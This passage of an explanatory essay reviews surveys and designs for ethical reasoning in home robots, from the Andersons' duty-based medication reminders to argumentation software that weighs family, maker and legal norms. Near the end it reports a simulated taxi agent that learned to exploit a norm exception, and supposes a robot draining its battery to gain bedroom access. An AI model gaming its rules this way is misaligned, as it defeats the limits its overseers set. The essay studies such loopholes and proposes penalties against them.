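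The main analysis covered 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans recruited online. Among the Japanese participants, 50.6% said it was permissible for the robot to open the chute, but only 39.7% said so of the repairman. Americans hardly distinguished between the two (54.8% and 56.8%). Blame followed a similar pattern in both countries. When the chute stayed shut, participants gave the robot an average of 23.7 points of blame and the repairman 14.3, but for opening it they gave the two almost the same, 42.4 and 41.2. In the American sample on its own, the extra blame for an inactive robot was not statistically significant, but several earlier American studies had found it.

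People therefore seem less forgiving of a robot that holds back than of a human who does. Komatsu and colleagues suggest this may be because people can more easily imagine why a man would hesitate to kill. Even so, people blamed the robot much more for acting than for standing by, so a company that cared only about blame would still want it to leave the chute shut.

These figures also leave out everyone who refused to judge a robot morally, often because they thought its designers were responsible. Among participants who read about a robot, 18.7% of the Japanese and 25.1% of the Americans refused. Their answer is reasonable for a home robot, since the maker has usually decided in advance when it will hold back.

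### Somebody has to be in charge

In all these studies, the researchers had already identified the conflict and presented it to people. In *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots* (2023), Abbo and Belpaeme wanted to know how aware the public is of such conflicts. Their 17 volunteers from northern Italy, aged 15 to 29, began by listing what robots could do around the house. A facilitator then explained the idea of a robot that takes account of people's values, such as a vacuum cleaner that goes quiet when its owner makes an important call. The participants designed 12 robots with pen and paper.

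The participants mostly thought about chores. When they were asked to write a short post as a customer who used the robot every day, eight of the 17 imagined coming home to find the house in order and dinner ready. Abbo and Belpaeme conclude that people are largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might not match their values, and so are not worried about it.

Yet the same participants readily answered when the facilitator asked whom the robot should obey if it received conflicting orders. Nine of the 12 designs had an owner or administrator in charge. Four let other users authorize particular actions. In two, the robot would work out whom to obey from the family hierarchy, and in another two it would freeze. One participant wanted the robot to ask for reasons. In his example, one person tells it to clear the table and another tells it not to. By asking why, it learns that the second person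 would like another glass of water.

An administrator can settle a quarrel between two people in the room, but not a user's disagreement with the maker. The participants did think about outside companies when it came to data, and many wanted all of it to stay in the house, but few seem to have considered that a company might also influence what the robot does. They were also young, and people find it easy to favour having an administrator when they expect to fill that role themselves. In Emma's flat, the administrator might well be her daughter rather than Emma.

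Abbo and Belpaeme describe this as a pilot study, and 17 volunteers from one region cannot show how aware the public is. Still, their finding raises the possibility that many respondents to the other surveys were forming a view on the question for the first time as they answered it.

### Which values researchers ask about

People can rate only the values that a researcher includes in the list. For *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed 43 papers published between 2006 and 2023 and discussed the results with six European experts on ethics and technology. They grouped 26 topics under eight values: agency, autonomy, connectedness, dignity, equity, privacy, virtue and welfare. They distinguish agency from autonomy in an unusual but helpful way. Agency includes needing less physical help from other people and not being forced by the robot,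 while threats to autonomy include emotional dependence and manipulation. A robot that fetches things for Emma adds to her agency, but if it also coaxes her away from the whisky, it may reduce her autonomy.

Little of this research concerns the home. Of the 43 papers in the review, 24 deal with health care. Only one, the survey by Li and colleagues, falls under "home", and the reviewers took none of their eight values from it. All 43 papers came from researchers working in North America or Western Europe, though a few studies had participants from Brazil or China.

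Han and colleagues built their test of robot planners by combining the eight values with the ten norms from the American and Chinese survey. Privacy was on both lists, which left 17 starting points for the actions a planner can choose from. Anything the earlier researchers overlooked could therefore be missing from the test too.

The large surveys of 2026 mostly measure whether people would accept a robot at all. In Japan, nearly 5,000 older adults, family members, caregivers and robot developers gave their views on home-care robots. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* reports that people who were open to using robots were more willing to have or develop them. University College Dublin's *Most willing to accept caregiving robots as solution to long-term care challenge* adds that women and younger adults were the most open. Healthcare in Europe's *Study explores openness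 for home-care use* reports that about 80% of users were willing to share personal data, while developers worried mainly about safety and privacy.

Researchers have also recently studied which jobs people would hand over to robots. In *Preferences for Domestic AI and Robots in Japan*, Omori, Nagase and Usui (2026) surveyed 4,951 married people about robots that cook. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile were more favourable to robots that handle logistics or heavy physical work than to ones that need close contact with people. Such results help companies decide what to sell, but a caregiver who would welcome a robot that carries the shopping may have no settled view on whether it should bring someone whisky.

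### From what people prefer to what a robot should do

Most of the people in these studies judged a robot they had never seen in person. Fischer et al. (2026), in *Astro, I'm Home!*, put the household robot Astro in a home for two months to find out where people would struggle with it, but the respondents to their survey only watched a video. Opinions can differ greatly once people have a robot in front of them. In one survey across 27 European countries, more than half of respondents wanted to ban robots from providing care, whereas studies of care robots in use have generally found favourable attitudes. Some of that gap may exist because people who dislike robots do not volunteer to try them.

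Suppose a survey had none of these faults, and a large, representative sample of people who knew the robot well said it should refuse Emma. There would then be a respectable argument for programming it to refuse. Human carers also take many of their norms from what patients, families and colleagues will accept. A company can publish a rule based on a survey so that people can inspect it and object to it, which is hard to do with a choice an engineer never disclosed.

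The argument is strongest when respondents nearly all agree, as they do that a patient should not be restrained, and much weaker when a modest majority decides how a stranger may live. Emma's claim to run her own life does not depend on how many respondents would like her to drink less, and they are not affected if the robot refuses her. An average can also obscure the views of the people who matter most, since healthy respondents are likely to outnumber those who, like Emma, depend on the robot.

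Surveys are more useful for choosing how a robot behaves before anyone in the house has given it instructions. It might tell the owner quietly about the allergy, ask before using a stored payment card, and call for help when someone has fallen and cannot get up. Where opinions divide, survey results can give the maker a reason not to settle the matter for everyone. Many participants already held that view. The poll respondent who wanted the patient and doctor to go through the programming together did not say what the robot should do about the drink, and cared more about who took part in the decision.

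## How a robot can be built to reason about ethics

A survey covers only the situations its researchers thought of, and a home robot will meet others. To deal with those, it needs a procedure that uses general considerations, such as Emma's health and her right to run her own life, to choose one action. Moor would call such a robot an explicit ethical agent. Researchers had built several such procedures before language models could control a robot, and three of them cover the main options. Susan and Michael Anderson's program infers a principle from cases that ethicists have judged. Alan Winfield's robots predict what each action would do to the people nearby. Beverley Townsend and colleagues ask people to write rules and then add exceptions.

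### Learning a principle from ethicists

The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson first considered utilitarianism, which judges an action by the pleasure and displeasure it causes, because a machine can calculate the total. But the best total can come from sacrificing one person for the majority, so they turned to the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross. In 1930 Ross listed seven prima facie duties, including keeping promises, avoiding harm and doing good. A prima facie duty is binding unless a weightier duty overrides it, so someone should break a trivial promise to prevent serious harm. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty wins, and the Andersons wanted a program to discover one.

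The Andersons started with a dilemma from medicine. A patient refuses a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The choice involves three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The Andersons scored each action on each duty, from −2 for the worst violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. This produced 18 possible cases, and they took the right answers from a book by two bioethicists.

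The program received four of the cases, along with the same four reversed as examples of wrong answers. To compare two actions, it subtracted one set of scores from the other, and it learned how large the differences had to be for one action to win. It began with a rule so loose that any action beat any other, then tightened it until it fitted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The final rule gave the accepted answer in the other 14 cases. The test was easy, since all 18 cases concerned one dilemma and the answers came from one book, but it showed that a program could recover a pattern of judgement from very few examples.

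#### When the robot reminds, accepts or reports

The Andersons then applied the principle to a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine and can report a refusal to an overseer, usually a doctor. In their 2010 *Scientific American* article, "Robot Be Good", they wrote that under this principle the robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.

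The scores below are for preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, in that order. The first row's scores come from *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018), which restates one of the Andersons' cases in numbers. The other two rows are made-up cases on the same scale.

| What the medicine does | Tell the overseer | Don't tell | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
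| Makes the patient a little more comfortable | 0, +1, −2 | 0, −1, +2 | Accepts the refusal |
| Brings a large benefit | 0, +2, −2 | 0, −2, +2 | Tells the overseer |
| Prevents some harm | +1, 0, −2 | −1, 0, +2 | Tells the overseer |

In both the first and third rows, telling scores a total of −1 and keeping quiet scores +1, so a robot that simply added up the scores would keep quiet in both. The principle treats the two cases differently because any harm justifies telling the overseer, while a loss of benefit justifies it only if the loss is severe.

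The scores also change as time passes. The doctor enters when the medicine is due, the most harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to develop, the most good the medicine could do, and how long before that good is lost. Suppose Emma has a tablet due at nine in the morning, and the harm from missing it would reach the maximum score of 2 after ten hours. At nine the robot brings the tablet and reminds her, and she refuses. If the harm score rises steadily and the principle counts a score of 1 as harm, the robot e-mails her doctor at two in the afternoon. If the tablet could only make her a little more comfortable, the score would never get high enough, and the robot would leave her alone.

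Under the Andersons' 2007 wording of the principle, a health worker was to challenge a patient's refusal only if her decision was not fully autonomous, for instance because she misunderstood her condition or was in pain. The 2010 wording drops that condition and assumes that the patient is a competent adult. If Emma understood the risks and still refused her tablet, her decision would stand under the 2007 wording, but her doctor would get an e-mail under the 2010 wording.

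#### From three duties to seven

The Andersons put the principle into Nao, a plastic humanoid robot just under two feet tall. All the learning happened while they were designing the software, so the robot did not revise the principle based on anything its patient did.

With the roboticist Vincent Berenz, they later extended the method to six actions and seven duties. As Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, set out, the robot first registers a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether its battery is low, whether the patient has refused medicine and whether she has been still for too long. From these it scores every action on every duty. In their worked example, a reminder is evidently due. Three of the duties (minimizing harm, avoiding long spells without interaction and preventing immobility) score zero throughout, which leaves four:

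| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Charging, reminding and looking for a task each add up to −1, so the robot uses the learned principle to break the tie and chooses to honour its commitment to remind. Michael Anderson told the Great Bend Tribune that the robot repeats this calculation every hundredth of a second. He regards even recharging as an ethical choice, because a robot that wastes its battery may be unable to help someone later.

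The method's great advantage is that the robot can explain its actions. Dennis and Fisher (2018) note in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that it can report how two options compared on each duty and then cite the part of the principle that decided between them. Emma could find out that the robot had e-mailed her doctor because the harm score had reached 1, and she could then dispute that score.

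#### Whose judgement the program learns from

Hooker and Kim object that the method is only as good as the intuitions it learns from. They cite evidence that irrelevant details sway people's moral intuitions. They also cite evidence that professional ethicists do little better than anyone else, but concede that it concerns how well ethicists' conduct matches their beliefs. Susan Anderson, by contrast, told the Great Bend Tribune that robots should learn from ethicists because ordinary people have "a pretty bad record". Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) add that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

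Nearly everyone rejects restraining a patient, but opinions divide over how hard a robot should press someone who is seriously ill to take medication. The Andersons argue that a machine should not make decisions on its own where ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that not choosing is itself a choice, and in the medication case they are right, because a robot that does nothing when the patient refuses has accepted her refusal.

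They also object that if violating one person's autonomy would benefit 10,000 others, the program would have to score the violation at −10,001 to prevent it, but only at −2 if one other person would benefit. This objection assumes that the program adds up scores. The learned principle uses thresholds instead, so it could forbid a serious violation however many people would benefit.

Hooker and Kim would replace intuition with tests of whether a plan is consistent. One test is whether the reasons for the plan would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted on them. Another is whether the plan interferes with other people's plans. By that standard, telling the overseer doesn't violate the patient's autonomy even if she would prefer secrecy, because a preference is not a plan. If she would lose privileges as a result, the robot may still report her, provided that she agreed to this beforehand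 and had a realistic alternative. Requiring prior consent is sensible, and the Andersons' scores leave it out. The narrow definition of autonomy is harder to accept, since many patients would feel that a robot reporting on them had taken away some of their control, even if it left all their plans intact.

Training examples are also scarce. In *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022) had a care robot learn on the job from a human "ethical teacher". In their illustration, a care home resident asks the robot, Hal, to take insulin for her from another resident, Dave. Hal consults the teacher, who asks whether Dave is diabetic. From six labelled examples, the program learns that taking someone's insulin is unethical unless the robot knows that the person is not diabetic. The rule is sensibly cautious because it forbids the action when the robot lacks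 the information. But six examples cannot cover cases such as a borrowed inhaler or a shared bottle of whisky, and Dyoub and colleagues list the shortage of training cases among their main difficulties. Their method also gives a great deal of power to the teacher, who in a private flat might be Emma's daughter.

### Predicting what each action would do

The Andersons' robot depends on a person to estimate the harm. In 2014 Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory published a design in which the robot estimates the harm itself. It runs each available action through an internal simulation of itself and its surroundings to predict what would happen to everyone involved. This software, called a consequence engine, is separate from the robot's ordinary controller and filters the controller's options. Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech had earlier designed a similar separate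 checker, an "ethical governor", to veto unlawful attacks by autonomous weapons.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, use the example of a person walking towards a hole to explain how a robot can score the outcomes of its actions. The person and the robot each score 0 if they stay safe, 4 if they are in a collision and 10 if they fall into the hole. If the robot carries on towards its own destination, the person scores 10 and the robot 0. If it steps into the person's path and they collide, both score 4. When the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot picks an action that is safe. Otherwise it must pick the action that harms the person least. In this example, it therefore steps into the person's path, although it normally avoids collisions.

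#### The e-puck and Nao experiments

The Bristol group tried this on e-pucks, small, simple wheeled robots. One had a consequence engine, and others stood in for humans, heading for the hole but programmed to swerve around obstacles. With one stand-in in danger, the robot diverted it every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs, including both in 9%, and neither in about 42%. The result depended on which stand-in moved first and whether the robot had time to reach them. The robot itself never fell in.

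The e-pucks' program was less strict than the rule that people come first. It gave each action a weighted total based on how close the action would bring the robot to its goal and to the "humans", and on whether it would put anyone in danger. The robot then took the action with the highest total. People came first only because the researchers chose weights that produced that result.

A later version, from 2016, ran on Nao humanoids and again used a weighted sum. Dennis and Fisher explain that the e-puck version had tested all the possible moves on a grid, while the Nao version tested only a sample generated by the underlying controller. An ethical layer that works this way can choose only from the options it is given. If nobody has programmed the controller to include calling a neighbour, the ethical layer cannot choose it, however well it would score. The Bristol researchers were working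 on a version that could request more options when none was good enough.

#### What formal verification proved

Experiments show only what a robot did in the runs that people observed. Dennis and colleagues wanted a guarantee, so they used model checking, in which a program explores every possible course of events in a system and tests whether a given statement is always true. Because this works only if the number of possible situations is finite, they rebuilt the engine in a simple programming language and replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in a single move, and each of the two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

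The engine adds up the severity scores of each action's outcomes for humans and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then repeats this process on the remaining actions using the outcomes for the robot, so no gain for the robot can make up for extra harm to a person.

The model checker proved that the robot always reached its target, and that a person in danger never fell into the hole if the robot had a safe path to them. It could not prove that nobody ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. One of the two humans never fell, but the other fell with a probability of about 72%. The robot's ethical filter worked as designed, and the falls resulted from an ordinary decision about where to stand. Before either human had shown signs of danger, the robot always moved to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and from there it often could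 not get back to the second human in time.

Dennis and colleagues then tested the engine on its own, with four unnamed actions and every combination of four outcomes: a fall or a collision for either the human or the robot. They proved that the engine never picks an action that it predicts will make a human fall into the hole unless all the other actions would too.

The proof shows that the program follows the order of priorities its designers intended. It does not show that the order is right or that the simulation predicts correctly. It also applies to the rebuilt version, which uses strict priorities, while the physical robots used weighted sums. Dennis and colleagues point out that the engine looks only one action ahead, so the robot may end up in a position where every next action is bad. The engine also treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances, which they expect to be too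 simple for many cases, especially in homes, where a resident's privacy may compete with the need to report something.

A simulator also can't help with some of what matters most to people at home. It can predict that Emma will trip over a rug, but Dennis and Fisher point out that simulation is not an effective way to establish risks to someone's free will, and a robot may first have to find out what the person wants and how strongly. In their example of a resident who smokes, a home robot might check that he knows the dangers and, if he does, let him smoke without interfering again. The same policy would work fairly well for Emma's whisky, but it depends on a view about personal freedom that a simulation can't provide.

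### Writing rules with exceptions

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) leave the moral reasoning to people. Their method, described in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, turns social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms into rules a robot can follow. The people who write the rules should include users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers. Their example is a robot under development that helps someone get dressed at home, watches for signs of distress and controls the lights and curtains.

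The work has five stages:

1. The group lists the principles that apply. Townsend and colleagues start from Ross's seven duties and add others from the law, professional codes and local custom.
2. It translates each principle into something practical and matches it to what the robot can do. Respect for autonomy becomes asking for consent and following instructions, for instance, and voice recognition makes both possible. This yields simple preliminary rules.
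3. It looks for ways in which following a rule could offend against another norm.
4. It settles such conflicts where it can, by deciding which norm matters more in that setting, and writes the decision as an exception.
5. It checks whether the new exception causes fresh problems, and returns to stage three if it does.

One rule about curtains shows how this goes:

| Stage of growth | What the robot does | Gains | Loses |
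|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary rule | Opens the curtains when the user tells it to | Autonomy | Privacy, if she is undressed |
| First exception | Keeps them closed if she is undressed, and tells her why | Privacy, explanation | Autonomy, peace of mind |
| Exception to the exception | Opens them after all if she is highly distressed | Autonomy, peace of mind | Privacy |

Townsend and colleagues mention a further exception for when the lights are off at night and nobody could see in. The list of exceptions has no natural end, and they don't think it should have one. A rule that covered every circumstance would be too long for anyone to learn or use, so the group stops when another round no longer adds to its confidence. The rules are based on a form of logic in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, the robot is right to open the curtains until it learns that the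 user is undressed.

Everyone involved can read the finished rule and argue with it, which is harder with a list of weights. The first exception, for example, protects the user's privacy, but she is the one asking for the curtains to be open, and a competent adult can usually decide for herself who sees her. The second exception gives way only when she becomes highly distressed, so a user who asks calmly gets less than one who screams, and people may learn to scream. It also depends on the robot recognizing distress correctly. These problems do not count against the method, whose fifth stage exists to catch them, but they show how much the exceptions depend on who helps write them.

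Townsend and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They were also developing a formal language for the rules, along with ways to verify that a robot complies with them.

#### Where language models fit in

Language models can now do some of the work that Townsend and colleagues gave to people. Sermanet and colleagues had a model invent a case in which a rule would go wrong and then rewrite the rule to cover it, which automates something very like the loop between the third and fifth stages. The model works faster than a committee and can consider far more cases. But Townsend and colleagues consult carers and users partly to make the rules legitimate, and a model that writes exceptions by itself cannot provide that legitimacy.

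Besides reading rules written in ordinary language, a model may help with the old difficulty of turning what a robot senses into facts it can reason about. Dennis and Fisher observed that the earlier systems either used very simple methods to do this or had someone supply the facts. A vision-language model can at least attempt to judge from a camera image whether a person is undressed or upset.

Planning with a model is less reliable than following a formal rule, which gives the same result whenever its conditions are met. The planners that Han and colleagues tested usually chose the wrong action when their instructions conflicted with their default preference. One compromise is to use the model to assess whether the user is undressed or distressed, and a fixed rule to determine what the robot does next. Engineers could then verify the rule as Dennis and colleagues did. They would still have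 to test the model's assessments by experiment, and an incorrect assessment would make the robot apply a sound rule to the wrong situation.

### The choices that people make beforehand

Each of these designs would need someone to settle the case of Emma's whisky in advance. For the Andersons' robot, her doctor would have to enter how much harm a drink does and how soon, and the robot would apply a principle learned from ethicists to those figures. For Winfield's robot, an engineer would have to score the drink on a scale where a collision counts as 4 and a fall into a hole as 10, and the robot would act on that score. Under the method of Townsend and colleagues, a group that might include Emma as one member among several would decide whether a doctor's advice is an exception to the rule that the robot fetches what its user asks for.

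Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that someone must set their engine's priorities in advance, and that it cannot derive them from first principles. The robot's good behaviour therefore depends on those settings being secure. In a later experiment, researchers made a helpful robot of this type competitive by changing its goals. The three designs also do not show how to combine separate sets of rules from a family, a manufacturer and the law.

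Townsend and colleagues doubt that handing a hard moral question to a machine would resolve it. They expect that people who disagreed before would still disagree, and would also start to argue about whether the machine's answer was legitimate. For example, if the robot brought Emma her whisky, her daughter would want to know who had given it permission.

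## Combining the rules of the family, the maker and the law

Emma, her daughter, the robot's maker and the law could each supply the robot with rules, and those rules would sometimes conflict. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes software that keeps each party's rules separate. A component for each party builds arguments from that party's rules, and the software works out which conclusions can be accepted together. Liao and colleagues did not want to settle conflicts by majority vote or by always giving the same party priority.

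### The smart home and the marijuana

Their example is a smart home, though a robot with the same sensors would face the same choice. The home has indoor cameras and checks the air for dangers such as carbon monoxide. One day it detects marijuana in a teenager's room, in a place where possessing the drug is illegal. It can do nothing, tell only the parents, or call the police as well. Three parties have given it norms, and each norm serves one or more values:

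| Party | Norm | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A child who smokes marijuana is behaving badly | Health |
| Family | Parents should hear about a child's bad behaviour | Responsibility |
| Family | Once the parents know, the home should not call the police | Autonomy |
| Maker | Do good to customers | Customers' good |
| Maker | Obey the law | Legality |
| Maker | To do good to customers, don't report them to the police unless the law requires it | Privacy |
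| Law | A minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law | Health, legality |
| Law | The police should hear about illegal behaviour | Legality |

The teenager supplies no norms, only a claim that smoking marijuana for medical reasons does not count as illegal. From all this the software builds five arguments:

- **A (parents):** Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, so the parents should know, and once they do, the home should not call the police.
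- **B (law):** Smoking marijuana is illegal for a minor, so the home should call the police.
- **C (maker):** The company should do good to its customers, so the home should not call the police.
- **D (teenager):** The marijuana is medicinal, so nobody can conclude that smoking it is illegal.
- **E:** The sensors indicate that the smoking is recreational.

An argument can attack another's conclusion, one of its assumptions, or the step that connects them. A and C conflict with B because they reach the opposite conclusion about the police. D attacks B's step from smoking marijuana to illegality, and E attacks D's assumption that the marijuana is medicinal. None of the five arguments uses the maker's norm about obeying the law, although that norm could have put the company on the same side as the police.

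### Which arguments can stand together

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if none of its members attacks another. It *defends* an argument if, for every attack on that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A *preferred* set is conflict-free, defends all its members, and is not part of any larger set that meets both conditions.

Nothing attacks E, so E belongs to every preferred set. E attacks D, so D belongs to none. B cannot share a set with A or C. If a set includes B, B defends itself against their attacks, which gives {B, E}. If a set excludes B, it can include both A and C, because they don't conflict and A defends both of them against B. This gives {A, C, E}.

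The home calls the police under {B, E}, but under {A, C, E} it tells the parents and not the police. Neither set supports doing nothing, because nobody in the example argued for that.

Without E, nothing would attack D, and D would defeat B. The only preferred set would then be {A, C, D}, and the home would not call the police, however anyone ranked the values. The dilemma exists only because the software relies on its sensors to distinguish medical from recreational smoking, which is hard to do with a camera and an air monitor.

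### Ranking the values

To choose between the two sets, the software compares the values behind them. The set that supports calling the police is based on health and legality. The other is based on health, responsibility, autonomy, customers' good and privacy. Liao and colleagues assume this ranking, from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, customers' good, health.

Ranking individual values does not by itself rank sets of values, so the paper offers two principles for comparing sets. Under the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the second set, the first has a value that ranks at least as high. Under the "elitist" principle, the first set is at least as good if the second contains a value that no value in the first ranks below. When no two values tie, the democratic principle therefore compares the highest value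 in each set, and the elitist principle compares the lowest.

Under the democratic principle, legality outranks everything in the other set, so the home calls the police even though the other set contains more values. Under the elitist principle, the two sets tie because both contain health, the lowest-ranked value, so the home reaches no decision. The choice of principle therefore changes the outcome even though the family, norms and ranking stay the same.

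Changing the ranking changes the results again. The first row below is the paper's own case, and the other rows apply its two principles to different rankings.

| Ranking, highest first | Democratic | Elitist |
|---|---|---|
| Legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, customers' good, health | Police | Tie |
| Responsibility, legality, privacy, autonomy, customers' good, health | No police | Tie |
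| Legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, health, customers' good | Police | Police |
| Health, legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, customers' good | Tie | Police |
| Responsibility, privacy, autonomy, customers' good, health, legality | No police | No police |

Swapping the top two values is enough to prevent a call to the police under the democratic principle. Swapping the bottom two breaks the elitist tie in favour of calling them, even though nobody's view on calling the police has changed. The fourth row might surprise parents who put their child's health first. Health can't separate the two sets because it is among both the parents' reasons and the law's, so under the elitist principle the result depends on the low rank of customers' good.

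The arguments narrowed the options to two, but whoever chose the ranking and the principle made the moral decision. Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply the values and priorities when they approve a product. They add that the user could set the order in a system that cannot do great harm. They acknowledge that how to decide the ranking is an open problem and suggest that it may need another layer of argument. That layer could also end in a tie, and somebody would then have to rank its considerations.

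The design does make the decision easy to trace. The home could show the parents which observation and which two legal norms led it to call the police, and why it rejected the arguments against calling. The parents could see that the ranking of legality decided the outcome, and complain to whoever set that ranking.

### Ranking the parties only as a last resort

A later version drops the general ranking of values, on the grounds that people may never agree on one. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, first check whether the parties, each considered alone, already give compatible advice. If they don't, the software goes through up to three stages and can stop as soon as the conflict disappears:

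1. It puts all the parties' arguments together and works out which ones survive the attacks.
2. It pools the norms themselves, so that an argument can combine one party's norm with another's.
3. It ranks the parties, using rules that depend on the situation.

The paper's example is a smart speaker that overhears signs of a grave danger to society. The user wants it to protect people's privacy but also to report such dangers. The maker wants it to collect data without permission when it detects such a danger. The law requires the speaker to behave lawfully and companies doing business in Norway to follow the GDPR, the European data protection regulation.

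After the first stage, the speaker can either protect the user's privacy or collect the data and report the danger. The second stage pools the parties' norms, including the maker's norm that a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there. Combined with the law's norm, this produces an argument for following the GDPR that neither party's norms support alone, so the speaker now has three incompatible options. But in a variant where the law permits the speaker not to protect privacy, pooling resolves the conflict completely.

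In the original example, the speaker has to go on to the third stage, where the law outranks the maker whenever the device collects data. The law also outranks the user when there is a grave danger; otherwise the user outranks the law. The speaker therefore obeys the law, follows the GDPR and reports the danger. A party can't raise its own rank merely by insisting on its disputed description of the situation. But Liao and colleagues take the ranking rules as given, so someone outside the design still has to write them.

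Permissions can settle a case before it gets that far, because in this version a permission defeats a conflicting obligation. Suppose Emma's norm is that the robot must fetch what she asks for, and her daughter's is that it must not bring alcohol. If Emma asks for whisky, the two norms deadlock. If someone enters a legal norm that a robot may serve alcohol to an adult, it defeats the daughter's norm, and Emma gets her whisky without anyone having ranked her above her daughter. If the maker then adds a permission for the robot to decline requests for alcohol, that defeats Emma's norm as well, and the software recommends nothing. Most of what the law allows is allowed only because no law forbids it, so the results would depend heavily on who decided which of these things to enter as permissions.

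The paper also considers an "off" switch that would let users disconnect the advisor, so that it no longer limits the machine. In the marijuana case, it would matter whether the teenager could reach the switch.

### Training an agent with the parties looking on

In *The Jiminy Advisor*, stand-ins for the parties debate what the robot should do before it acts. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, objects that this takes a lot of computing and that it approves actions beforehand without learning from their results. It also stores every party's norms in the device, where others might read or alter them. A manufacturer might therefore prefer to reveal as little as possible about its own norms.

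Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, written at the University of Luxembourg under van der Torre, moves the stand-ins' arguments into the agent's training. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with numerical rewards. After each action, the stand-ins argue over whether a norm applied in the resulting situation, and the agent receives a penalty if it broke one. It learns to estimate the reward and the number of violations that each action will bring. It then considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and chooses the one with the highest expected reward. If two arguments attack each other and neither prevails, a fixed ranking of the parties decides between them.

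The test used a simulated taxi on a ten-by-ten grid, with stand-ins for the taxi company and the police. The taxi had to stay off the pavement, keep to the speed limit and avoid stopping on the road, with some exceptions. It learned to deliver its passenger without breaking a norm, and in the basic version it scored 77 of a possible 79 points. This setting is very different from a flat with people in it, but the result shows that an agent can learn norms whose exceptions come from different parties.

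In one version, the taxi also learned to exploit an exception to the speed limit. The limit did not apply when the taxi was running late with a passenger in the evening, so it waited until evening to collect its passenger. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. Similarly, a home robot that is allowed to enter Emma's bedroom only when its battery is nearly flat might learn to run its battery down. The thesis proposes training methods that penalize an agent for bringing about an exception and then taking advantage of it.

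Once training ends, the maker can remove the stand-ins, which keeps their norms private, and investigators can reconnect them after an accident. This design is less open than the earlier one. If the robot refused Emma something, she presumably could not learn whose norm was responsible until someone reconnected the stand-ins.

### A robot that acts for the mother

Putting one person in charge is much simpler. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021) describes a contest, held at a conference on human-robot communication, to design a robot that fetches things in a simulated home. The household is a single mother who is a police officer, her teenage daughter, the daughter's college-aged boyfriend, a baby and a dog. The house contains alcohol, the mother's work papers and her handgun. Seven teams tried, and one made a full submission, "Jeeves, the Ethically Designed Interface".

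That team started from three principles. The robot should prevent harm, respect people's privacy and act as an extension of the mother, doing only what she would accept. From these the team derived five rules for deliveries:

1. Only the owner of an item may have it delivered, but the owner may send it to anyone in the house.
2. The robot rejects a delivery that would create a hazard.
3. It delivers no alcohol while the mother is out.
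4. The person receiving an item must know how to handle it without damaging it.
5. The robot rejects a delivery if anyone the item could harm is near the person asking.

When the boyfriend asks for an alcoholic drink, the robot refuses unless the mother makes the request herself. When the daughter asks it to give the baby chocolate while the dog is in the room, it refuses because chocolate is bad for dogs. A person would probably put the dog in the kitchen instead. The robot takes the mother's confidential papers only to her.

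These rules are short enough for everyone in the house to read, and they make clear who is in charge, but they still leave conflicts. Under the first rule, the mother could not have the robot bring her the daughter's diary, but a robot that acts as an extension of the mother presumably would. Conflicts also arise because one person can hold several of the roles that Liao and colleagues give to separate parties. If the robot found marijuana in the daughter's room, doing what the mother would accept might mean keeping quiet or calling the police, depending on whether it treated her as a parent or as an officer.

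### Who gets a say, and who writes it down

Putting a parent in charge is reasonable in the case of a baby and a handgun. It is less reasonable for a daughter who is nearly grown up, and it does not suit Emma well. Emma is a competent adult, so the robot ought to act as an extension of her and bring her the whisky. If it were set up as an extension of her daughter instead, Emma would live under rules written for a child.

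The Jiminy design could represent more people's views, but the marijuana example makes little use of this. The value called autonomy is that of the parents, who want to deal with the matter without the police. The teenager's claim has no value attached to it, so it cannot affect the ranking, and a sensor reading defeats it. The teenager could also have norms, such as one against reporting what happens in a bedroom, but somebody would have to ask the teenager for them.

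Guests are served less well. The 2023 paper argues that people who merely share an environment with a machine should have some choice about how it behaves. But each party has to supply its norms in advance, and the boyfriend who turns up on a Friday night has not done so. The competition entry includes him only as someone the robot refuses.

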